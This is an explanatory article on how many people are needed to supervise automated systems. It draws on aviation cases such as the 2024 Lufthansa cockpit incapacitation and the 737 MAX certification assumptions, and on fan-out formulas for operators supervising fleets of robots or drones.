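# Crewing levels and independent verification in human oversight of automated systems

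## What crews of automated systems do and what makes a check independent

The crewing level of an automated system is the number of people on duty to supervise it, together with their roles. Every airliner, ship and spacecraft needs one, and now so do fleets of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Long-haul airliners of the 1950s commonly carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better radios, navigation computers and automatic engine monitoring replaced those three roles, and manufacturers now propose to do without the second pilot for part of the flight.

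### A cockpit with one pilot in it

On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was cruising over Spain on its way from Frankfurt to Seville, with 205 people on board and the autopilot engaged. The captain left for the lavatory and the security door closed behind him. Thirty-six seconds later the co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, had a seizure.

Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, in *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), reconstructed the rest from the flight recorders. Within 46 seconds, the co-pilot's involuntary movements had switched off one of the flight-control computers, changed the weather radar's mode and pressed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. The aircraft rolled five degrees, but the autopilot corrected the roll, kept the aircraft on its planned route and made the next turn. An air traffic controller called three times and got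 no answer. The captain came back after eight minutes and tried the normal entry procedure several times, then the emergency code, before the co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened the door by hand. No pilot had supervised the aircraft for about ten minutes. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed safely.

The captain had been working the radio, and his assigned role on that leg was to monitor the automation. When he stepped out, the flight lost his help with both tasks, and nobody remained to cross-check what the co-pilot did. The captain was also the only person who could replace the co-pilot, and he was now locked out of the cockpit.

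European rules allow a pilot to leave the cockpit for this reason, and on an ordinary day it would not have mattered. Medical screening could not have helped, because the co-pilot's illness had produced no earlier symptoms. The investigators found three other cases in European records that show the value of a second pilot. In each, a pilot suddenly collapsed and moved the controls, and in two of them the autopilot disconnected. Both pilots were in the cockpit all three times, and the healthy one took control immediately.

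### Five jobs

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguished a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. For example, an autopilot repeatedly measures the altitude and moves the control surfaces, while the pilot only sets the target and occasionally adjusts it. The broad sense also includes computers that only condense data for display, or expand a short command into detailed actions without feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of machine is at work, because they see and do everything through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who notices a late passenger and presses the "door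 open" button.

Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short essay, made the diagnosis of problems a separate step. Both lists concern what a supervisor does with a machine. A crew adds duties that its members have towards one another, and for setting a crewing level it helps to sort the whole into five jobs:

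- Operate: give the machine its goals and settings, and do the work it leaves to people, such as talking to controllers.
- Monitor: watch the machine and its surroundings for anything wrong, whether or not an alarm has sounded.
- Verify: compare a particular action, decision or output with what it ought to be. When one crew member does this to another's action, or to the automation's output, it is a cross-check.
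- Take over: assume direct control at once when the machine or a colleague fails.
- Stand in reserve: be available to replace a crew member after some delay.

Crew members who can take over and those in reserve are easy to confuse on a roster, but they differ in how soon they can act. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), examined extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot is alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. A pilot who has just woken suffers from sleep inertia, a grogginess that impairs judgement and can last up to 35 minutes. The resting pilot is therefore a reserve, and only one pilot is available for a failure that needs hands on the controls within seconds.

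Crews of the same size can therefore do quite different sets of jobs. Every arrangement below has two pilots on board and someone operating the aircraft.

| Where the second pilot is | Who monitors the automation | Cross-check on decisions | Someone to take over at once | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the other seat | Both pilots | Yes | Yes | Already in place |
| In the lavatory | One pilot | No | No | Awake, behind a locked door |
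| In the lavatory, with a cabin crew member in the cockpit | One pilot | No | No | Awake, with someone inside to open the door |
| Asleep in a rest area | One pilot | No | No | Must wake, recover and take a briefing |

Regulators, airlines and investigators have disagreed about whether a cabin crew member should sit in when one pilot leaves the cockpit. EASA recommended two people in the cockpit at all times after the Germanwings crash of March 2015. Some airlines objected that this created more security risk than it removed, and in 2016 the agency replaced the recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risk. Lufthansa required a second person for a time, then dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission supported the arrangement after the Madrid incident, because a cabin crew member could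 have recognised the seizure quickly, raised the alarm and opened the door. It recommended that airlines reassess the risk.

The disagreement is partly about what the extra person is there to do. A flight attendant in the cockpit cannot fly the aircraft or cross-check a choice of route, but is probably very good at detecting a sudden collapse. Partial incapacitation is harder to detect. Rutten and colleagues considered having cabin crew look in about every 15 minutes. They expected these visits to reveal a pilot who had passed out, but doubted that they would reveal one who had become confused. A fellow pilot does better because he or she watches continuously and understands the work. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten's team, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes.

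### Four tests of independence

An independent check tends not to fail in the same cases as the thing it checks. A check that fails whenever that thing fails is of little use. When two safeguards fail together for a shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors who run the department's nuclear and industrial sites, says that any operator, however proficient, can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This is a sound argument for second checks, but it depends on the two operators being independent. Measuring how often two people make the same mistake takes experiments, but four questions can reveal a shared cause before anyone runs one.

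A second check is not independent if both checkers rely on the same information. Near Madrid, two air traffic controllers relied on the same wrong callsign. The controller who got no answer from the Lufthansa flight contacted the neighbouring sector, where the aircraft was due next. Another Lufthansa aircraft happened to call that sector at the same moment, and the controller there mistakenly addressed it by the silent flight's callsign. The first controller heard this and assumed that the missing aircraft had turned up. The next exchange with the flight came eight minutes later, when the captain, back in his seat, asked to descend. For a similar reason, the U.S. Department of Energy does not accept a light that indicates a valve's position as sufficient reason to skip checking the valve, though a verifier may use the light together with other readings from the process.

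A verifier who stands beside an operator may not reason separately. When the operator reads a step from a procedure, finds the labelled valve and turns it, the verifier is likely to assume that the action was right. But the operator may have misread the procedure or the label, and the verifier has adopted the operator's conclusion without working it out. The department's remedy is to separate the two people by time and distance, so that the verifier comes later, alone, and goes through the procedure from the beginning. Even then, verification in the guide's sense means checking against established criteria, so if the written procedure is wrong, two people who follow it faithfully will both approve the wrong valve position.

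The independence of a check depends partly on whether the person doing the work and the person checking it have different incentives. A mechanic and an inspector who both earn a bonus when the aircraft leaves on time have the same incentive, even if their instruments and training differ. Incentives can also undermine a person's check on a machine. Sheridan and Hennessy described an operator who receives a computer's answer but cannot see the grounds for it. If a mistaken override would have serious consequences for the operator, the operator may never override the computer. Although the operator is nominally checking the computer, agreeing is safer for the operator, who will tend to agree even when the computer is wrong.

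One test of a check is whether each person can stop the action. The captain outside the cockpit door had his own information and judgement and good reason to act, but he could not reach the controls for the two minutes and 37 seconds between his first attempt to enter and getting in. The controllers were in a worse position because they could call the aircraft but could not steer it.

The same feature that helps a check on one of these questions may hurt it on another. A verifier who arrives an hour later is free of the operator's influence but too late to prevent an error. That delay is acceptable for a valve that can simply be turned back. The guide prescribes concurrent dual verification where a wrong move would immediately shut down critical equipment. The operator and verifier each identify the component for themselves and agree on the action before the operator carries it out with the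 verifier watching. This makes the verifier somewhat less separate from the operator but able to stop a wrong move. Whoever designs a check has to decide whether separation or the ability to stop an error matters more for the action involved, and it is a mistake to choose the later check merely because it looks more rigorous.

### Omission and commission errors

People who supervise automation go wrong in two characteristic ways, and a second person helps against each only under certain conditions.

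An omission error occurs when a crew misses a problem because the automation did not report it. GPS spoofing, the broadcast of false satellite signals, can cause one. The navigation display shows a wrong but plausible position, no alarm sounds, and the crew flies on. Rutten and colleagues rank failures with no alert and no obviously absurd reading as the most difficult to detect. Detecting them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. A second pilot who watches the same display and waits for the same alarms adds almost no protection against such failures, but one who compares the position with a ground radio beacon might catch the error.

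A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction despite contradicting information. For example, a pilot commits this error by shutting down the left engine in response to a failure alert when the temperature and vibration readings point to the right engine. A better sensor would not have helped, because the contradicting evidence was already on the panel. A colleague can help by reading the other instruments before agreeing and being willing to object.

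In the Madrid incident, the aircraft's systems issued a master caution and a master warning in the first minute of the seizure. The alerts were correct, but no one was able to respond to them.

### Three questions about any crew

The size of a crew bears on three separate questions, and evidence on one of them is often taken to settle the others.

The crew of the Lufthansa flight could handle the workload throughout. Cruising on autopilot is light work for one pilot. The workload was high when the captain later had to fly, talk to controllers and divert by himself, but his training was sufficient.

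The autopilot happened to be working correctly during those ten minutes, but if it had begun to follow a wrong route, nobody on the aircraft would have been in a position to notice.

The system survived the loss of one person, but only narrowly. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission notes that this autopilot disengages when a push moves the rudder pedal more than ten degrees from its trimmed position, which takes between 450 and 500 newtons. The co-pilot pushed with up to 488 newtons. The aircraft performed as designed, as the commission found, but the design did not guarantee that the autopilot would stay on through a seizure, and it disengaged in two of the three comparable cases.

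A change in crewing can improve one of these answers without changing the others. A second pilot asleep in a rest area helps the system survive the loss of the first, but cannot catch errors while asleep. An assistant who takes over the radio lightens the workload, but a wrong heading is as likely to go unnoticed as before if the assistant never looks at the flight instruments. In one simulator trial of extended minimum-crew operations, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Rutten and colleagues nevertheless concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, the regulatory requirement that a new arrangement be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Their main reasons were the difficulty of detecting incapacitation, the missing cross-check and the sleep inertia of the pilot in reserve.

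## Setting the minimum crew from the tasks it must cover

A minimum crew is the smallest one that can do every necessary task in time, both on an ordinary day and during any failure the operator has decided to plan for. To find it, list the work first and count the people last:

1. List the tasks in normal operation, with the place where each happens and the time it takes. Monitoring and verifying belong on the list, although skipping them usually has no visible effect that day.
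2. List the tasks again for each credible failure. The loss of a crew member counts as a failure.
3. Mark the tasks that must happen at the same time, and those that keep a person in one place.
4. State how soon each response must come, and find evidence that people in that job respond that fast.
5. Take one person away, share out the tasks again and repeat. The minimum is the last crew that left nothing uncovered.

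Average workload is a poor guide to the minimum crew because it doesn't show when tasks overlap. Someone who is busy for only 20 minutes in an hour still can't cover two jobs that fall in the same five minutes at opposite ends of the building.

### How the United States certifies a flight crew

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design, including its minimum crew, before the aircraft can enter service in the United States. *Minimum flight crew* (2014), section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a crew sufficient for safe operation. The manufacturer must consider each crew member's workload, how easily the appropriate crew member can reach and operate the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do.

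The detailed criteria are in Appendix D to Part 25 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). They date from 1965 and were still there in June 2026. They start with six functions that any crew must cover: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

The FAA then considers ten factors that make those functions harder or easier. Three concern the equipment, namely how accessible and simple the controls are, how visible the warnings are and how well they indicate the right action, and how far the aircraft isolates failures automatically. Four concern the work itself, namely the number and urgency of procedures, the concentration required, the monitoring that systems need en route, and the communication and navigation workload. The remaining three are actions that take a crew member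 away from their station, emergencies that lead to further emergencies, and the incapacitation of a crew member.

The incapacitation factor applies only where the operating rules, which are separate from certification, already require at least two pilots. *Single-pilot airline operations* describes two pilots as the international minimum for large commercial aircraft. If legislators allowed a single pilot, the factor as worded would no longer apply, even though losing a pilot would then be most dangerous.

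*Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), an FAA advisory circular, describes one acceptable way to meet the requirement. The manufacturer picks periods of flight when time is short and calculates what share of the available time the tasks take up. If the tasks in one minute take 45 seconds, for instance, the workload is 75%. There is no absolute standard for what percentage is too high, so the manufacturer compares the result with that of a cockpit already proven in service. The method suits visible work, such as moving a control or entering data, but a pilot silently comparing two instruments will look idle. The comparison with an existing cockpit is also less useful when a new design greatly changes the level of automation, which is often when a manufacturer wants a smaller crew.

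In the flight tests that follow, crews fly realistic routes in bad weather and dense traffic, on full working days. Some flights begin with equipment already out of order, within the limits that airlines must observe, and the testers then simulate a further failure in the air. For an aircraft that needs two pilots, the manufacturer should also show that one can land it safely if the other is totally incapacitated at any point in the flight. The final judgment rests on structured opinion. Pilots rank the workload coarsely, and the certification team must agree that properly trained crews can perform all their tasks.

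The FAA supported the incapacitation test with accident figures from January 1980 to July 1989. Private and other non-airline flying had 262 cases of pilot incapacitation, with 180 deaths, and commuter and charter flying had 32 cases, with 32 deaths. The FAA attributed all these deaths to flights with a single pilot. The large airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Without flying hours, these counts do not show how often pilots are incapacitated, but they show rather clearly how much a second pilot helps when it happens. The FAA cited them to explain its reluctance to approve single-pilot airliners.

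American certification leaves out most of the fifth step. The FAA acknowledges that the manufacturer's design usually fixes the crew size from the outset, so the tests cover only the proposed crew size. Certification doesn't require testing a larger crew for comparison, and only the incapacitation test removes a crew member.

### Where the flight engineer's tasks went

Pilots' unions fought for decades against the last large reduction in airline crews, from three people to two. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) reviewed the dispute at its height. President Reagan had appointed the task force after the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, objected to the FAA's approval of two pilots for the DC-9-80, a new version of an existing jet. Its members were McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Drinkwater, the head of aircraft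 operations at a NASA research centre; and Leaf, an Air Force general.

The third person was the flight engineer, whose job began in the 1930s, when Pan American carried a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. From 1948 American rules required an engineer on any transport aircraft heavier than 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) at take-off, using weight as a crude substitute for complexity. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with the workload criteria and certified the first DC-9 for two pilots.

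By then the engineer was doing, or could do, several different things, and they did not all go to the same place.

| The third person's task | What replaced it in a two-person cockpit |
|---|---|
| Repairs at remote airfields | Nothing; airlines no longer needed this on domestic routes |
| Operating engine, fuel and electrical systems | Simpler or automatic systems, with the remaining controls in the pilots' reach |
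| Watching the system gauges | Automatic monitoring and a warning panel in the pilots' view |
| Looking out for other aircraft | The two pilots and air traffic control |
| Catching the pilots' mistakes | The two pilots' checks on each other |
| Dealing with cabin and company calls | The pilots, unless the airline kept such calls out of the cockpit |
| Helping when a pilot collapses | The remaining pilot |

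Automation therefore took over the engineer's work on the aircraft's systems, but it did much less to replace the engineer as an extra observer. ALPA argued that even the systems work had partly moved to the pilots, who would have less information continuously in front of them than an engineer did. It also argued that two-person crews were often overloaded in unpredictable but common situations, and that crowded skies required a third observer. Manufacturers and most airlines answered that a third person with little to do became bored and distracted the others, and that the engineer's seat had a poor view.

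On incapacitation, they argued that if the engineer collapsed, a pilot had to leave the controls, restrain the engineer and set up the engineer's panel, and could not operate or monitor that panel once back in the pilot's seat. In a cockpit designed for two, the remaining pilot could reach all the controls. The location of the controls can matter as much as the number of crew, which is why the American rule covers both.

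### What the 1981 task force could and could not show

The task force of McLucas and colleagues compiled 230 accidents to scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had linked 74 of them to the crew. Aircraft with two-person crews had 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures, against 1.73 for three-person crews. Per million flight hours, the two-person rate was higher, at 1.58 against 0.96. Neither difference was statistically significant. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

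The two groups also differed in many ways besides crew size. The three-person aircraft had significantly more total accidents per departure, but most of that gap came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. The task force reviewed the files of all 74 crew-related accidents and found that no investigator had considered crew size as a cause, even indirectly.

Reports of lesser incidents gave the unions some support. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews did. When three-person crews reported near-collisions that they had noticed in time to evade, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. McLucas and colleagues gave this evidence little weight because nobody had verified the reports and they often had to infer the crew size from the narrative.

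They contrast it with a study of approach and landing accidents, in which the third crew member had warned of a deviation in only two of twelve cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a study of accidents leaves out every approach in which a warning prevented one.

ALPA reasonably objected that the workload analysis by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, averaged the load over time, which hides the peaks that the analysis is meant to find. McDonnell Douglas also conceded that its technique did not measure mental work. But ALPA's alternative was worse, because it counted duties from manuals and checklists, many of which fell before take-off or after landing, when nothing was urgent.

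In the DC-9-80 test programme, crews flew airline-style schedules for three days at a time, with late changes of approach, equipment failures and simulated incapacitation. The pilots unanimously judged two people sufficient. ALPA read the same daily logs and noted that the crews had made numerous errors although their workload never became high, which raised the question of how many they would make under pressure. The pilots' unanimity also deserves some caution, because the task force found that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

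ALPA wanted the FAA to test both crew sizes on the same simulator scenarios. The task force refused to recommend this. It said that training, experience, personality and cockpit design all affect performance, and that no practical experiment was likely to isolate the effect of crew size. This may well have been true in 1981, but if a real difference would have been too small for an experiment to detect, the failure to find one in messy accident records is only modestly reassuring.

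The three members concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. They also found nothing in the planned Boeing 757 and 767 or Airbus A310 that would require a third crew member. They described the safety records of two-person and three-person aircraft as statistically indistinguishable, and inferred that two-person crews were "at least as safe". This inference is slightly stronger than the data support, but it drew on more than 19 million departures with two-person crews, in aircraft whose designers had reassigned most of the engineer's tasks.

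Two pilots have since become the usual crew, and ALPA now defends the second pilot with some of the arguments it once used for the third crew member, including monitoring and incapacitation. The reduction from three to two is not a precedent for going to one, because a two-person crew that loses a member still has a pilot. Deciding whether one pilot is enough has to involve going through the full list of tasks again.

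### Counting on a check that the crew cannot perform

The worst mistake in this procedure is to record that the crew will notice and correct a failure without checking whether a crew can. Boeing made this mistake with the 737 MAX, which has two pilots.

The aircraft had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser.

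After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviewed what Boeing had assumed about pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, immediately trim away the extra force and follow memorised procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. According to ThePrint, pilots were expected to take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

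Boeing classed the failure as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it had determined that pilots could react within four seconds. Yet early in the programme, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, as Aviation Week reported in *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Several Boeing employees knew of this but did not tell the FAA.

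*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing's assessment had not rated the failure as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In 2016, company specialists considered whether such a fault could trigger MCAS repeatedly. They decided against a redesign because they assumed the crew would manage with familiar techniques, in effect relying on the pilots' reaction instead of a second sensor.

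Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. But Boeing's engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this movement in service, so the test left out the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. A crew could reasonably have started with any of several checklists.

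Three crews met this failure:

- The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, which is 55 times the assumed four seconds. The pilots worked through three checklists and landed safely.
- Another Lion Air crew took the same aircraft out on its next flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few, when they did not fully correct the movement. All 189 people on board died.
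- In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did find the cutout switches. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, however, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the end, and MCAS activated once more. All 157 people on board died.

Each of these crews had two pilots, and both crews that crashed tried to counter the nose-down movement. But the design depended on them diagnosing the problem correctly within seconds while dealing with several alerts at once. The preliminary evidence does not show whether better training would have prevented either crash. The NTSB's recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions and instead addressed the assumption about how pilots would respond.

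The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to require the same of manufacturers of other large airliners. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, the manufacturer would have to improve the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, to make those methods part of certification, and to require displays that show pilots which action to take first.

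Even a crew that nearly always succeeds can be a weak safeguard if the failure it must handle is common enough. Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, reported that American authorities had credited 99 of 100 crews with reacting successfully within ten seconds, yet still projected that MCAS could cause 15 more crashes. Boeing afterwards changed the software so that MCAS first checks its two sensors against each other and works only when they agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can override with the control column.

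Anyone filling in a task list should credit a crew with catching a failure only after ordinary crews have caught it in time in a test that reproduces the whole failure and every alert it triggers.

### A small worked example

Suppose software at a waterworks controls the flow of water and the dose of chlorine. In normal operation, the staff adjust the settings, answer the phone and test a water sample by hand once an hour. One person can easily do these tasks in turn.

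The minimum crew should be able to handle a frozen chlorine sensor. When the software detects this failure, it hands control back to the staff, who must run the plant from the desk, warn the distribution centre and find out how much chlorine is in the water.

| Task after the failure | Deadline | Time it takes | Crew of two | Crew of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow and dose from the desk | Start within 1 minute | 15 minutes | First person | Covered |
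| Phone the distribution centre from the desk | Call within 5 minutes | 1 minute | First person, while controlling the plant | Covered |
| Test a sample in the pump room | Result within 10 minutes | 4 minutes | Second person | **Uncovered** |

A lone operator has 19 minutes of work in that hour, because the phone call overlaps with the time at the desk. The average load is only 32%, but it reaches 130% in the first ten minutes, when the desk work takes nine minutes and the sample test takes four, in different rooms. The sample therefore goes untested, and the operator sets the dose without knowing the chlorine level.

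This failure therefore requires at least two people. Losing one of them to a collapse during the failure would leave the same gap, and the owner has to decide whether that combination is credible enough to require a third person. A second chlorine sensor with its reading displayed at the desk might be a cheaper remedy, provided that whatever froze the first sensor would not freeze the second.

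## Calculating how many machines one person can supervise

Companies that run robotaxis or drones want one person to supervise many machines, whereas the waterworks needed two people for one plant. To set a crewing level, a designer has to know how often each machine needs a person and for how long. These two figures determine the fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. The same calculation is a starting point for remote operations centres for ships and for the review of AI agents' work.

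### The basic formula

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person needs to restore that performance once attending to the machine. Suppose a robotaxi drives by itself for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of help. After giving that help, the operator has 30 minutes for other vehicles, enough for ten of them at three minutes each. With the first vehicle, that makes 11:

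fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 30 ÷ 3 + 1 = 11

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result by adding up the demands on the operator's attention. Each vehicle needs three minutes of attention in every 33, or one eleventh of the operator's time, so 11 vehicles use all of it.

Neither neglect time nor interaction time is a fixed property of the machine. Olsen and Goodrich describe a curve on which a robot's effectiveness falls the longer its user ignores it. Neglect time ends where the curve crosses a minimum acceptable level, which somebody has to choose. More obstacles make the curve fall sooner. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the job also takes longer. Greater autonomy can also take up more of the user's time than it saves. A robot that took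 its orders as statements in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take the user even longer.

The formula also assumes that no two of the 11 vehicles ever need help at once, that the operator notices each need immediately, and that nobody takes a break. The result is therefore an upper limit, and most later research has examined how far below it real operators fall.

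### Measuring fan-out

Neglect time is harder to measure than it looks. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first placed simulated robots at random points in a maze, gave each a random goal and timed how long it kept making progress. This method failed because it produced much longer times than they saw in actual use. Videotapes showed that actual times were shorter because users often redirected a robot heading for a dead end before it got stuck, and gave short, easy goals to robots they did not trust. Users also sometimes kept watching a robot that was moving well, so it was active but not neglected.

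Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula divides activity time by interaction time and omits the "plus one". The two versions agree if the machine keeps working while the operator attends to it, as a car does while someone steers it. If the machine stands still during the interaction, Olsen and Wood's result is one lower, because it includes only machines that are working. In the robotaxi example, it includes the ten vehicles that are driving but not the one stopped for help.

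Interaction time was harder to observe because most of the work happens in the user's head. The user has to decide which robot needs attention, recall what it was doing and work out a solution before entering a command. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time and fan-out, and divided the first by the second to get interaction time. To find the fan-out, they gave each user 18 robots, more than anyone could handle, and counted how many were moving on average. The more direct method is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, but this takes many trials at every fleet size.

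Olsen and Wood first tested students paid a flat fee, who often did not try hard. They then had groups of eight race each other for prize money, using three kinds of robot with identical controls.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
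| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Olsen and Wood call the computed interaction time "interaction effort". It did not differ significantly between the robots, as the formula implies when the controls are the same. This is a fairly weak test, because the effort figure itself comes from the formula. But effort rose by 25% to 46% when Olsen and Wood made the interface worse by shrinking the display so that users had to scroll.

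In a further race, as Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They attribute the drop in effort to users having fewer active robots to monitor and fewer situations to recall. This implies that interaction time grows with the fleet, so a company that times its operators with two vehicles each and puts the result into the formula will overestimate how many they can handle.

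### What the operator believes about the machine

Olsen and Wood had noticed that users step in early when they don't trust a robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built this into the formula by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In their validation study, the two most common older formulas both overestimated fan-out.

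In the robotaxi example, an operator who expects trouble after ten minutes will return to each vehicle every ten minutes. If each visit still takes three minutes, this operator can supervise only about four vehicles, although each could run unattended for 30 minutes. An operator who expects a vehicle to run for an hour will leave it idle about half the time if nothing signals that it has stopped.

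*Fan-Out Revisited* concerns a person's belief about how long a robot will work alone, which researchers cannot simply time. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes one way to capture it, a game in which the player sends simulated robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone. The game then hides the robot's actual movements and shows only a projected path and a countdown based on the estimate, so the player cannot keep watching the robot. The software can calculate how long each robot will actually work alone from its speed and task. It also counts the active robots every second, which gives a measured fan-out to compare with each formula's prediction.

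Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), found the new model more accurate in three successive experiments. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the advantage in a different test environment with more uncertainty. Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, but the error is in the same direction as the one Olsen and Wood saw two decades earlier. Perkins also found that operators who commanded robots in groups could run larger teams but had more difficulty observing and directing any single robot.

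Operator training matters as much as vehicle autonomy in setting a crewing level. A software update that doubles how long a vehicle can run unattended will not double the fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise, until operators learn to rely on the longer run time. Relying on it before the vehicle can safely run that long is dangerous.

### Time spent waiting

A vehicle that needs help may have to wait for it, either because the operator is busy with another vehicle or because the operator has not noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula:

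fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting times came from an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences and changed the plan as targets and threats moved. There were two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning software. The most basic version showed a table of times, while the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

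In the busier session, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software, with the smallest cut for the most automated version. Most of the waiting came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed attention, rather than from queues. This failure accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of delay only when the operator was doing nothing else. The operator therefore had time to help but didn't know that help was needed, so a better alert may help more than a smaller fleet.

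One version of the software highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested changes to the schedule. This made things worse, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and failed to notice drones in trouble. They could not effectively control their four drones.

Each version had only three people, so the exact percentages should not be applied to other systems, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against doing so. They also cite several earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, whereas the basic formula assumes operators are busy 100% of the time.

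### A queue with 11 vehicles

Queueing theory can predict the part of the delay caused by a busy operator. Suppose the same robotaxis still need help every 30 minutes on average, for three minutes on average, but both times now vary at random. If the times follow exponential distributions, short times are common, long ones are rare, and the chance of a stop in the next minute does not depend on how long the vehicle has been running. This is a finite-source queue, because only the 11 vehicles can join it and a vehicle that has already stopped cannot call again.

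The calculation takes five steps:

1. Divide the average help time by the average running time: 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1.
2. Give the situation in which no vehicle has stopped a weight of 1. For each additional stopped vehicle, multiply the last weight by the number of vehicles that were still running and by 0.1. This works because, over a long period, the fleet must go from two stopped vehicles to three as often as it goes back from three to two.
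3. Add up the weights. For 11 vehicles they are 1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.99, 0.79, 0.55, 0.33, 0.17, 0.07, 0.02 and two tiny ones, and the total is 6.126.
4. The operator is idle only when no vehicle has stopped, which is 1 ÷ 6.126, or 16% of the time. The operator is therefore busy for the other 84%.
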